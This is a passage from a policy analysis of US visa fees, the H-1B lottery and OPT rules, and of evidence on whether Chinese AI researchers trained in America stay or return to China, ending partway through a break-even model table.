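Unlike Proclamation 10043 and Rubio's announcement, which single out Chinese students, the rules on working after graduation apply to every nationality. Their main stated purpose is to protect American workers' jobs and pay, but they also affect whether Chinese graduates trained in the United States can stay, and therefore who takes AI skills back to China.

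### The $100,000 payment

On September 19, 2025, Trump signed Proclamation 10973, which imposed the $100,000 H-1B fee for a year. As Fishman explains in *Court Rejects Chamber of Commerce's Bid to Bar $100K H-1B Entry Bar* (2025), Trump's stated reason was that employers were using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper, less skilled foreigners. The fee was meant to stop this while still letting companies hire "the best of the best". Fishman supports the fee and writes for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration.

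Employers owed the $100,000 fee mainly for workers who were abroad. *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy as Appeal Continues* (Whiting, 2026) reports that they also owed it if they asked for a consulate to issue the visa, or if a worker already in the country had lost lawful status. Trump imposed the fee under the same law he used for Proclamation 10043. That law lets a president restrict foreigners' entry, and someone who changes from an F-1 to an H-1B in California has already entered, so employers didn't owe the fee for graduates like Ning.

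An American AI company choosing between two equally good Chinese researchers, one finishing a doctorate at Stanford and the other at Toronto, would have avoided the $100,000 H-1B fee by hiring the one from Stanford. The fee therefore favoured graduates of American universities, as long as they did not leave the country. NAFSA's *Navigating Policy Uncertainties of Post Study Employment* (2026) quotes inSpring, a visa-services firm, as saying that all of the dozens of H-1B employers it works with had become unable or unwilling to petition for anyone abroad. This is one firm's account of its own clients, but it suggests that many employers treated the fee as a ban.

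### The fee in court

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued over the H-1B fee in Washington, D.C. It argued that the law lets a president keep out a class of foreigners but does not let him charge their employers. Judge Beryl Howell ruled against the Chamber on December 23, 2025, finding that the law also lets a president place "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate" on entry. She wrote that Congress could have ruled out payments but had not. The Chamber appealed.

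Twenty states, led by California, sued separately in Massachusetts. They argued that the fee would make it harder for public universities and hospitals to recruit, according to Clark Hill's *First Circuit Reinstates District Court's Order Vacating $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them on June 8, 2026. He held that the fee was an unauthorised tax and that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*.

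The government appealed three days later and asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to let it keep charging the fee during the appeal. The court refused on July 24 because it thought the government was unlikely to win. It still had to decide the appeal.

The courts disagree because Howell looked for words in the law forbidding a payment, while the First Circuit looked for words clearly authorising one, and neither found any. If the appeals court in Washington sides with Howell, the Supreme Court may have to resolve the disagreement.

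Trump extended the proclamation for another year on September 18, 2026, as Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports. The extension did not revive the fee, because Sorokin's order still stood. A second ruling against the fee came in late September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that a federal judge in California cancelled the policies implementing the fee because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedures.

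With these orders in place, an employer filing an H-1B petition in December 2026 owes only the ordinary charges, not the $100,000 fee, wherever the worker is. But DHS promises in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) to collect the fee again if the courts allow it, so a company planning to hire someone from Beijing next year cannot rely on it staying blocked.

### The proposed replacement

That document, published in August 2026, proposes a new fee of $103,265, almost the same amount as the old one. The new fee would also cover the graduates whom the old one spared. Barnes & Thornburg's *US considers new six-figure fees following appellate court decision* (2026) explains that it would apply to every petition under the annual limit, including those for people already in the United States. A company would have to pay it for Ning even if she never left California.

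DHS calculated the figure by dividing about $8.78 billion of yearly government costs by the 85,000 places available. About 34% of the money would go to the agency that handles the petitions, and almost as much to the immigration courts, which hear asylum and deportation cases. The department concedes that it has never before moved one programme's costs to another on the grounds that the second programme's users can better afford them.

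It relies on a different law from the proclamation, one about recovering the cost of immigration services. It has also asked for public comments, which addresses at least part of the California judge's objection. Sorokin's objection could be harder to overcome, because a charge that mostly pays for services the employer doesn't use still looks rather like a tax.

DHS thinks employers can afford the fee. It cites a 2026 working paper by the economist George Borjas, who found that H-1B workers earned 16.1% less than Americans of the same age, sex and education who did the same kind of work in the same places. At the median H-1B salary of $133,000, an employer would save about $25,500 a year and recover the fee in roughly four years.

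However, Borjas's figure is an average for all kinds of H-1B jobs. If an AI company pays Ning as much as it would pay an American, it saves nothing on her wages and has to decide whether she is worth another $103,265. She might also leave before the four years are up. Bo Cooper, an immigration lawyer quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), calls the fee risky for employers hiring recent graduates. Employers would get no refund if the government denied the petition, and the worker could move to another company. A rival that hired Ning a year later would not have to pay the fee, because someone already counted under the annual limit can change jobs without being counted again.

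The department also estimated that higher fees barely reduce the number of petitions. It based this on petitions from 2021 to 2025, when fee increases were far smaller, and it did not yet have a full year of data on employers' behaviour under the $100,000 payment. It expects the fee to hurt small employers. One payment would exceed 1% of annual revenue for 11,051 of the small employers it studied, or 76%.

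Nobody owes this fee in December 2026. If DHS finalises the rule, the fee will apply to petitions filed in 2027, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), which expects lawsuits.

### A lottery that favours high pay

Cozen O'Connor's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* explains that a company would owe the proposed fee only when it files the petition, after winning a place for its worker under the H-1B cap.

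Until 2026, salary did not affect a worker's chances in the H-1B lottery. Visa Lawyer Blog (2026) reports that the government selected 118,660 of 336,153 people, or 35.3%, in the lottery for fiscal year 2026. At those odds, a graduate whose employer entered her three years in a row would have had about a 73% chance of being selected at least once.

A DHS rule that took effect on February 27, 2026, just before the next draw, gives workers whose pay is high for their occupation and area a much better chance of winning than those whose pay is low. The Department of Labor divides pay for each occupation and area into four levels, and an employer must state which level its offer reaches. The worker gets one entry in the draw at the lowest level, two at the second, three at the third, and four at the top.

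New graduates are at a disadvantage because employers usually pay them less than experienced people in the same occupation. But a company that wants a particular graduate can get her more lottery entries by offering a higher salary. Large AI companies can do this more easily than start-ups. The weighting may therefore make it easier for the Chinese AI researchers whom rich companies value most to stay, and harder for lower-paid graduates.

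### A fee before the first job

The third charge, the OPT fee proposed in October 2026, would come earlier. Ning's university would have to pay the $70,000 before recommending her for OPT, and the other $30,000 before the STEM extension.

The fee is tied to the university's recommendation, not the job, so a graduate could change employers without triggering another payment. Visa Lawyer Blog notes that universities could pass the cost on to the graduate, to other students or to employers. Many probably would, since a university has little reason to spend $100,000 so that an AI company can employ one of its former students for three years. A university might recommend only graduates whose employers agreed to repay the fee, which would again favour those with offers from rich companies.

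*Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work* (Ma and Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that DHS defends the fee by calling OPT a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor". NAFSA replies that the programme fills shortages in technical jobs. The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal, until about December 7, so universities don't yet owe anything. DHS could finalise the fee after that, but universities or business groups may sue.

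### Three job offers

Suppose Ning has just finished her doctorate and has US job offers from a large AI company, a small non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a university. The table shows the cost of hiring her under each rule, on top of the ordinary charges.

| Rule | Large AI company | Small safety non-profit | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force, December 2026 | Nothing extra, but must win the lottery | Nothing extra; no lottery if it counts as a research organisation | Nothing extra, no lottery |
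| $100,000 payment, if courts revive it: Ning changes status in the US | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 payment, if courts revive it: Ning is in Beijing | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Proposed H-1B fee | $103,265 | $0 if it counts as a research organisation, otherwise $103,265 | $0 |
| Proposed OPT fees, if her university passes them on | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000, or $0 if it can skip OPT | $0 if it skips OPT |

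If both proposals took effect, the company could owe $203,265 for employing Ning on OPT for three years and then on an H-1B. If she stayed for all nine years, this would average about $22,600 a year. A large AI company could pay this for a researcher it was sure about. It might hesitate over a new graduate, since it would have to pay at least $70,000 before the graduate started work and might still lose the H-1B lottery.

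Whether the proposed H-1B fee and the annual limit would apply to the non-profit depends almost entirely on its legal classification. Non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit and would be exempt from the fee, but Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, warns that being a non-profit is not enough. A group that mainly runs experiments on AI models has a good case for exemption, while one that mainly campaigns for AI laws probably doesn't, even if it employs a few researchers. If the non-profit weren't exempt and had a budget of $2 million a year, the fee for Ning alone would take about 5% of it.

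The university can hire Ning most easily, because it can petition for an H-1B as soon as she graduates, without the lottery or the proposed fee, and she would not need OPT. A non-profit that counted as a research organisation could do the same. However, the proclamation made no general exception for either, so both would owe $100,000 for a researcher hired from abroad if the courts reinstated the payment.

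Starting at a university might only postpone the cost. Ning would not have been counted under the annual limit, so if she later wanted to join an AI company, the company would have to enter her in the lottery and pay the proposed fee. She could do good safety research in those years, but she would not get to test a company's unreleased models or argue with its managers about whether to release them.

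### What a graduate takes home

Unlike Proclamation 10043, the OPT and H-1B rules push out people American universities have already trained. The benefit to Chinese AI developers depends on how many of them go to China and what they contribute there. The government has mostly defended the fees as protecting American workers or raising money, and neither aim requires it to consider where the graduates go next.

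The two proposed fees would send people home at different stages, with different knowledge. A graduate who cannot get OPT because nobody will pay the fee leaves with what she learned at university. She may understand how to train a model and have read every important paper on alignment methods, but she has not worked at an American AI company. If she gets OPT but then fails to get an H-1B, she leaves after up to three years at one, and may know a great deal more about both building powerful models and testing them for dangers. This tacit knowledge matters on both sides of the trade-off, and the lottery and the H-1B fee would send home people with more of it than the OPT fee would.

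When companies can't get a visa for a worker, some move the job abroad rather than lose the worker. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), the economist Britta Glennon studied what American multinationals did after the annual limit on H-1Bs fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Using visa records and government data on the companies' foreign branches, she compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with companies that had not. If both groups would otherwise have grown abroad at the same pace, any extra growth among the heavy users must have come from the visa shortage.

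Companies that used H-1B visas heavily expanded more abroad, both by hiring at existing branches and by opening new ones. The increase was concentrated in Canada, India and China. Glennon estimated that the average multinational added less than half a job abroad for each visa it failed to get, while the most international companies added nearly one.

Her results are good evidence that visa shortages move skilled jobs out of the United States, but her data predate the current AI boom and cover companies in many industries. She also counted jobs rather than tracking workers, so a new job in Shanghai might have gone to someone who had never lived in the United States. There are signs that companies are responding the same way now. Reuters reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company and a major user of H-1Bs, has been moving to expand in India as visa screening has changed.

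The country the job moves to affects how AI knowledge spreads. If Ning's employer sends her to its Toronto office, she can keep working with the same colleagues on the same models, and Chinese developers gain nothing directly. If it sends her to a laboratory in Beijing, she can move to a Chinese company without relocating. The small safety non-profit probably has no foreign office, so if it cannot sponsor her, she will have to look for another employer.

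## Are fewer Chinese AI researchers coming to the United States and staying?

Fewer Chinese students are coming to the United States than before the pandemic, and a growing share of China's top AI researchers work in China. But most Chinese AI researchers who were already in America have stayed. Arrivals and departures need to be counted separately because only people who come and then leave take American training home.

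### The fall in enrolment

The usual source for student numbers is *Open Doors*, a yearly count by the Institute of International Education, an American non-profit. 中国侨网, citing the 2026 edition, reports that the number of Chinese students peaked at about 373,000 in 2019–20 and has fallen every year since, to about 254,000 in 2025–26. Huxiu gives the figures for undergraduates and graduate students. Subtracting these from the totals gives the table's third row, which covers people on OPT or taking courses that don't lead to a degree.

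| Chinese students in the US | 2019–20 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 148,000 | 75,000 | −49% |
| Graduate students | 137,000 | 114,000 | −17% |
| OPT and non-degree | 88,000 | 65,000 | −26% |
| Total | 373,000 | 254,000 | −32% |

Proclamation 10043 exempts undergraduates, but the number of Chinese undergraduates fell by half, which accounts for about three-fifths of the whole decline. So the proclamation can't have directly caused most of it. Cost probably matters more to undergraduates than to graduate students, since 82% of foreign undergraduates pay mainly with their own or their family's money, compared with 54% of foreign graduate students. When the institute asked universities why foreign enrolment fell again in autumn 2026, they mainly named American visa and entry rules, the rising cost of a degree and competition from other countries. Parents may also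 keep a child away because of a policy that doesn't apply to undergraduates, especially if they expect the child to want a master's degree later.

The proclamation could still explain a good part of the smaller fall among graduate students. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 new students a year, about three-quarters of them at master's level. If a master's degree takes two years and a doctorate six, each blocked student removes about three years of enrolment on average. After several years, the United States would have 9,000 to 15,000 fewer Chinese graduate students, which is between two-fifths and two-thirds of the actual fall of 23,000. Official refusals alone, of which there were about 1,100 to 2,000 a year from 2021 to 2024, would explain at most a quarter of the fall.

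This calculation is rough because it assumes that universities did not give the empty places to other Chinese students, and that Chinese graduate enrolment would have stayed at its 2019–20 level without the proclamation. Enrolment might have grown, as it did among Indian students, whose number in the United States rose by 35% in 2022–23 alone.

### Fewer visas in 2025

From May to August 2025, when most new students get their visas, the State Department issued 40,034 F-1 visas to Chinese students, according to Caixin. That was 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024, when it issued 61,075. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) quotes a fall of 46% from the average for 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020. Several outlets reported the sharp fall in August 2026, a year after it happened.

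Rubio threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas during these months, but this was probably not the main cause of the fall, because Chinese students fared no worse than foreign students overall. NAFSA calculated from the same State Department data that F-1 visas for all nationalities fell by 36%, slightly more than for Chinese students. The PIE News, an education news site, puts the fall at 62% for India, 72% for Nepal and 52% for Nigeria. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists causes that affected many countries: the pause in interviews, heavier vetting, Trump's travel ban, and staff cuts that left fewer people to process visas. The ban did not cover China, but the other three could have reduced visas for Chinese students without any policy aimed at China.

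Chinese enrolment fell by only about 4% in 2025–26 because most students already had visas. The full effect of one summer with fewer new visas takes years to appear, as larger classes graduate and smaller ones replace them.

A similar visa count for summer 2026 is not yet available because the State Department publishes its monthly figures late. Niskanen Center's *June 2026 Legal Immigration in Numbers Status Update* (2026) found that at the end of June the latest figures covered September 2025. Border records are more up to date. Huxiu cites a report in *Nature* that people from China entered the United States on student visas about 23,000 fewer times in August 2026 than in August 2024. These entries include students returning from a summer at home, so part of the drop may be due to students who stayed in the United States all summer because they were afraid to travel.

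None of these figures separates AI from other subjects. A drop of 23,000 entries could include a thousand future AI researchers or very few.

### Most of those already there have stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang, who work for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, studied AI researchers directly in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). They started from an older sample of 675 people with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Exactly 100 of these were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. "Chinese-origin" means that a researcher's first degree is from a Chinese university, the usual proxy when nationality isn't recorded.

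Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or working as postdoctoral researchers.

With only 100 people in the sample, a stay rate anywhere from 79% to 92% would fit the data. Even the bottom of that range rules out a mass return. Sheehan and Zhuang compare their result with a historical stay rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came for doctorates. Xie and colleagues also report 87%, but their figure is an average for 2005 to 2015 across all of science and engineering, and they describe it in their supplement as the share of doctoral graduates who intended to stay.

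A head count also doesn't show how much more some researchers matter than others. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. The return of one of the founders, Yang Zhilin, may have mattered more to Chinese AI than the other nine combined. Yang earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the strongest that anyone can download.

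All 100 researchers had reached the United States before the proclamation, and Sheehan and Zhuang published their results less than three months after Trump announced the H-1B fee. Their study therefore shows that established researchers stayed through the China Initiative, the pandemic and several years of bad relations between the two governments, but it can't show whether someone like Ning, who would arrive in 2026 without a job or permanent residence, will stay.

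### More top researchers now work in China

Another Carnegie study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), seems at first to point in the opposite direction. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China found that 41% of the top AI researchers they traced worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States led by 46% to 27%.

Ma and Yang also used NeurIPS. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and they traced more than 10,000 of those authors from first degree to current employer. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the career histories came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to the conference. Researchers write these histories themselves. AI tools helped process them, and people checked the results.

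Earlier editions of the study used much smaller random samples. If researchers in one country fill in their OpenReview profiles more carefully than those in another, some of the change since 2022 may come from the new method. The 2022 starting point is also uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang put the shares that year at 42% for the United States and 28% for China. On their figures the American share fell by eight points rather than twelve, though China has still moved ahead.

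The table shows what happened to Chinese-origin researchers. Ma and Yang found that 57% of them worked in China in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The last two rows follow from those percentages.

| Out of every 100 authors traced | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46 | 34 |
| Working in China | 27 | 41 |
| Chinese-origin | 46 | 57 |
| Chinese-origin and working in China | 26 | 39 |
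| Chinese-origin and working elsewhere | 20 | 18 |

The share of authors of Chinese origin working outside China barely fell, while the conference more than doubled in size. It accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the previous edition of the study. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, nearly twice as many Chinese-origin authors were working outside China in 2025 as in 2022. China overtook the United States mainly because it produced and kept so many new researchers, not because researchers in America returned to China.

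The two Carnegie studies do not conflict because they tracked different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 people who were in America in 2019. Ma and Yang counted everyone who had a paper accepted in a given year, including people who were still at school in 2019. A student who finished a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2021, stayed there for a doctorate and published at NeurIPS in 2025 would raise China's share in Ma and Yang's count without anyone having left America.

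Sheehan and Zhuang warned that the United States was keeping its Chinese researchers but seemed to be attracting a smaller share of new ones. Ma and Yang found that the country still draws many, with the Chinese-origin share of AI researchers working there rising by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

Ma and Yang also give a ratio of 30 to 1, which The New York Times reported in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' reprint of that article, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, one in China had "made the opposite journey". A reader could easily take this to mean that for every 30 Chinese researchers who come to America, only one goes back.

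The ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with American-origin researchers working in China. Yang Zhilin is on neither side of it because he is a Chinese-origin researcher who returned to China. The ratio also doesn't measure moves made in 2025, since a professor who came to California in 1998 is one of the 30.

The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but the change doesn't mean much. Ma and Yang's sample contained about 1,800 Chinese-origin researchers outside China, so a ratio of 30 to 1 implies only about 60 American-origin researchers in China. A few dozen more moving there would change the ratio a lot. The ratio is good evidence that very few people with American first degrees work on AI in China, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return home.

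The same caution applies to the American "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and the Chinese "net loss" of 1,729. Each figure roughly matches the number of people in the sample who work in that country minus the number who took their first degree there, so it reflects decades of migration rather than movement in a single year.

### People the conference does not count

NeurIPS authors are a reasonable proxy for people who do original research and publish it, but many people who build AI systems do neither. An engineer who keeps a training run going on thousands of chips may never write a paper, and the leading American companies no longer publish much about how they build their best models. The proxy also misses safety testers whose reports stay inside their companies, even though they have much of the tacit knowledge that a returnee could take to China. Part of China's lead may come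 from its researchers still publishing while some of the best-paid researchers in California have stopped. Peking University replaced Google as the top institution between 2022 and 2025, which is consistent with that explanation but also with Peking University having improved.

The few figures on company staff vary too widely for any one conference count to have predicted them. ifeng's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post essay by Ma, reports an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. It also mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

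Defining origin by first degree causes problems too. Ning's cousin will count as American-origin if he finishes his bachelor's degree in California. The number of Chinese undergraduates in the United States has halved, but in these studies that drop will appear, if at all, as a shortage of American-origin researchers rather than a loss of Chinese talent.

Not all Chinese-origin researchers in America come as students. Kaiming He earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Hong Kong, then worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he helped write the paper on residual networks, a way of training very deep neural networks that most modern AI systems use. He is now a tenured professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Someone on that path could arrive on an H-1B visa, which the proclamation does not cover.

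### How much did American policy cause?

Ma and Yang suggest two reasons why more Chinese researchers stay in China: better jobs there, and American visa restrictions, particularly on graduate students. They don't try to measure either.

Xie and colleagues looked for an effect of the Justice Department's China Initiative. They searched a database of scientific papers for authors with common Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later only from Chinese ones. In engineering and computer science, they found 77 such authors in 2010, 196 in 2018, when the initiative began, and 298 in 2021.

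The 52% jump in three years was only a slight acceleration in this field, since the number grew by about 12% a year from 2010 to 2018 and about 15% a year afterwards. Xie and colleagues had no control group of similar scientists whom the campaign did not touch, so they could not separate the campaign's effects from those of anything else that happened after 2018, including the pandemic. Some scientists counted as leaving in 2020 or 2021 may have been stuck abroad. Dennis Hu, the doctoral student stranded in China, might have been counted if he had published from a Chinese university while he was there.

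Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. They warn that people who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the effect. They also note that very few had actually left, and 89% of those surveyed wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

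The best causal evidence comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that uses data from researchers' CVs and publications to study the effects of growing tension between the United States and China. Like Glennon's earlier study of offshoring, it uses difference-in-differences, which compares how behaviour changed in a group exposed to an event with how it changed in a group that was not.

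Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Among ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States, productivity fell by 8% to 11% and the rate of leaving rose by 10%. That 10% is relative to a small number. If five in a hundred researchers would have left anyway, a 10% increase means that five and a half in a hundred leave.

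To see how the effects on students combine, suppose 1,000 Chinese students would have started American doctorates and 87% of them would have stayed. If 15% fewer come, 850 start. If those who finish are 4% less likely to stay, the stay rate falls to about 83.5%, and about 710 people remain instead of 870. Of the 160 who would otherwise have stayed, about 130 never came and about 30 came and then left. The number who train in America and then leave rises only from 130 to about 140. On these estimates, tension between the two countries mainly reduces the number of Chinese students who train in America, and adds very few to the number who return home after training there.

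The estimates cover many sciences, not just AI, and they do not isolate the effect of Proclamation 10043. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier draft found a 16% fall in doctoral entry between 2016 and 2019, before the proclamation was issued. Flynn and colleagues concluded that formal policy changes alone could not explain the pattern, and that Chinese students and scientists were reacting to what they saw as hostility. If so, repealing a rule might not bring them back.

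### Other reasons to stay away

The effects of the pandemic are hard to separate from those of the visa rules because it began within months of the proclamation. In February 2020 Trump barred foreigners who had been in China during the previous two weeks, and in March China restricted travel in the other direction. Sheehan and Zhuang note that in late 2025 there were still fewer than 30% as many daily flights between the two countries as before the pandemic. A student who started a master's degree in Shanghai in 2020 because she couldn't fly to the United States may have stayed there for her doctorate.

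Since 2025 American universities have also had less money for doctoral students of any nationality. Huxiu reports that 42 leading research universities enrolled 11% fewer new doctoral students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier. At MIT, new federal research grants fell by more than 20%. In May 2026 the university expected nearly 20% fewer new graduate students than in 2024, excluding its business school and a few programmes that were still admitting students. Even with a perfect visa record, Ning could lose her place because her supervisor had lost a grant.

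Chinese employers have become much more attractive. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes Ma describing China's AI industry, which includes companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, as "formidable". KrASIA, a business news site, reports that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to recruit returnees, and that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent. Sheehan told the site that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that this was no longer true in 2025. Stanford HAI found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers have never left China to study or work.

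These companies would have become more attractive under any American visa policy. Their growing appeal probably explains much of the change in Ma and Yang's figures, since the Chinese AI industry grew enormously between 2022 and 2025 while the proclamation stayed the same. But visa restrictions and Chinese job offers also reinforce each other. Researchers with a good offer in Beijing are less willing to put up with a year of security checks, and those who are refused visas become candidates for employers there.

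### China's own travel limits

The Chinese government has also limited foreign travel by top AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, Bloomberg reported in May 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links the limits to fears that Western companies were poaching these staff. By the end of September the limits also covered spouses and children, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor. According to the same report, founders of promising start-ups and leading researchers and managers at large companies need permission from the central authorities even for a short private trip.

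Broader rules took effect on September 15, 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the Chinese government can now stop people from leaving if it considers them a danger to "industrial or technological security". One ground is a suspected breach of China's controls on exporting technology. Japan's Kyodo news agency reported that the rules were aimed at executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, and that it was not yet clear how strictly officials would enforce them.

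These limits affect established staff more than students, so they would probably not stop Ning from leaving Beijing for her doctorate. They would make it much harder for a senior DeepSeek researcher to take a job in California, even with a US visa. They also make it harder for such researchers to attend conferences abroad, where they might talk to American colleagues without moving.

The limits might even raise the American stay rate. A Chinese researcher in California with an offer from DeepSeek must now consider that, if she accepts, her husband and children may need Beijing's permission to go on holiday. Some people in her position will stay in the United States, and those who go to China may find it hard to leave again. From September 2026, the numbers moving in either direction will reflect decisions in Beijing as well as Washington, making the effect of the American rules even harder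 to measure.

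## Does restricting movement slow Chinese AI development?

Refusing a student a visa slows Chinese AI only if she would have learned something valuable in America and then used it in China. Supporters of the restrictions believe many students would have. A doctoral student in a strong American laboratory spends years running experiments beside leading researchers, and she may then work for three years at a company that publishes little about its methods. If the United States turns her away, any Chinese employer that later hires her gets someone with less experience. She also never works for an American company whose secrets she could copy.

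Critics answer that students who are refused visas continue their research elsewhere. Without a visa, Ning would probably do a doctorate at a good Chinese university and then work for a Chinese company. If she would otherwise have stayed in California, as seems likely, the refusal gives China a researcher and takes one from the United States.

Whether visa restrictions slow Chinese AI development depends on how many admitted students go home, how many refused students work on AI in China, and how much American training improves their work.

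### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

The most detailed evidence is about one company, DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed investors so much in January 2025 that the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to find out where everyone who wrote the company's first five papers had studied and worked. In June 2026 they extended the study to seven papers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

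| DeepSeek's authors | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named on the papers | 223 | 356 |
| With known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never based outside China | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| With any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Average citations, those with a US affiliation | 2,168 | 4,108 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

In the 2026 data, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The 80 authors with American experience were the most cited group at the company.

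A supporter of restrictions can point to those 80 people, who are DeepSeek's most accomplished researchers. Most of them now work in China with skills they acquired in the American system, a pattern that Zegart and Johnston themselves described in 2025 as a "one-way knowledge transfer". On this reading, American universities helped train a leading competitor's staff, and a stricter visa policy would have weakened it.

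A critic can point to the 145 researchers who never left China. They helped build some of the best models in the world, and US visa restrictions could not have prevented their training because they never sought it in the US. If China can train researchers this well, a student refused a visa loses less by staying there.

Zegart and Johnston side mostly with the critics on policy. Their 2025 summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, calls for the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers, both to attract and to keep them, and to improve science teaching in its schools. In 2026 they named two problems: some people trained in the United States leave, and some top researchers trained in China never come. Refusing visas would not keep anyone in the United States, and more students would train at Chinese universities instead.

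These authors' US ties were also often brief. Of the 49 authors with US ties in 2025, 31 had them for just one year, which is too short for a doctorate. Some of the 31 may have been visiting students, and others may only have put an American address on a paper. Nine had spent five years or more in the country, and three of them still had an American affiliation. By 2026 this group had grown to 13, most of whom had returned to China. Johnston and Zegart found that the length of a stay did not predict whether someone returned, but 13 people are too few to settle that.

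Some of the American experience attributed to DeepSeek's researchers probably belongs to other people. OpenAlex infers which papers share an author, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. The American institutions listed for DeepSeek's researchers in 2025 include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell manufacturer, which are unlikely places to learn to build language models. The study also describes Wenfeng Liang as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, studied at Zhejiang University and has no publicly known American career.

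The data on the 31 people who wrote every paper are another warning sign. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had never been based outside China. In 2026, only ten of the 31 had never been. The group should be the same in both years, because anyone who wrote all seven papers also wrote the first five. It is more likely that the catalogue changed than that four core DeepSeek researchers took jobs abroad in the meantime.

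Errors like these could also explain part of the link between American experience and high citation counts. If OpenAlex merges three researchers into one profile, that profile combines their foreign affiliations and citations.

### When does a refusal slow China?

Suppose 1,000 Chinese students want to study AI in the United States. If the United States admits them all, a share *r* eventually return to work on AI in China and contribute an average of *T* each to Chinese AI. If it refuses them all, a share *h* work on AI in China anyway, without foreign training, and contribute an average of *U* each.

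Chinese AI gains 1,000 × *r* × *T* if the students are admitted and 1,000 × *h* × *U* if they are not. Refusal slows China only if admission would have given it more:

*r* × *T* > *h* × *U*, which means *T*/*U* > *h*/*r*

In words, a returnee must contribute more than *h*/*r* times what the same person would have contributed without going abroad.

Nobody has measured *h*, but 0.7 seems reasonable, as it allows for 30% of refused students to settle in a third country or leave AI. For *r*, ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed returned to China, a rate of 0.10. With these values, refusing 1,000 students would give China 700 researchers trained at home instead of 100 returnees, so it would slow China only if each returnee contributed more than seven home-trained researchers. If *r* is instead about 0.70, the DeepSeek figure, China gets about 700 people either way, and refusal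 slows it if American training makes them any better.

The table gives the break-even value of *T*/*U* for other assumptions.

| Share of refused students who work on AI in China (*h*) | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
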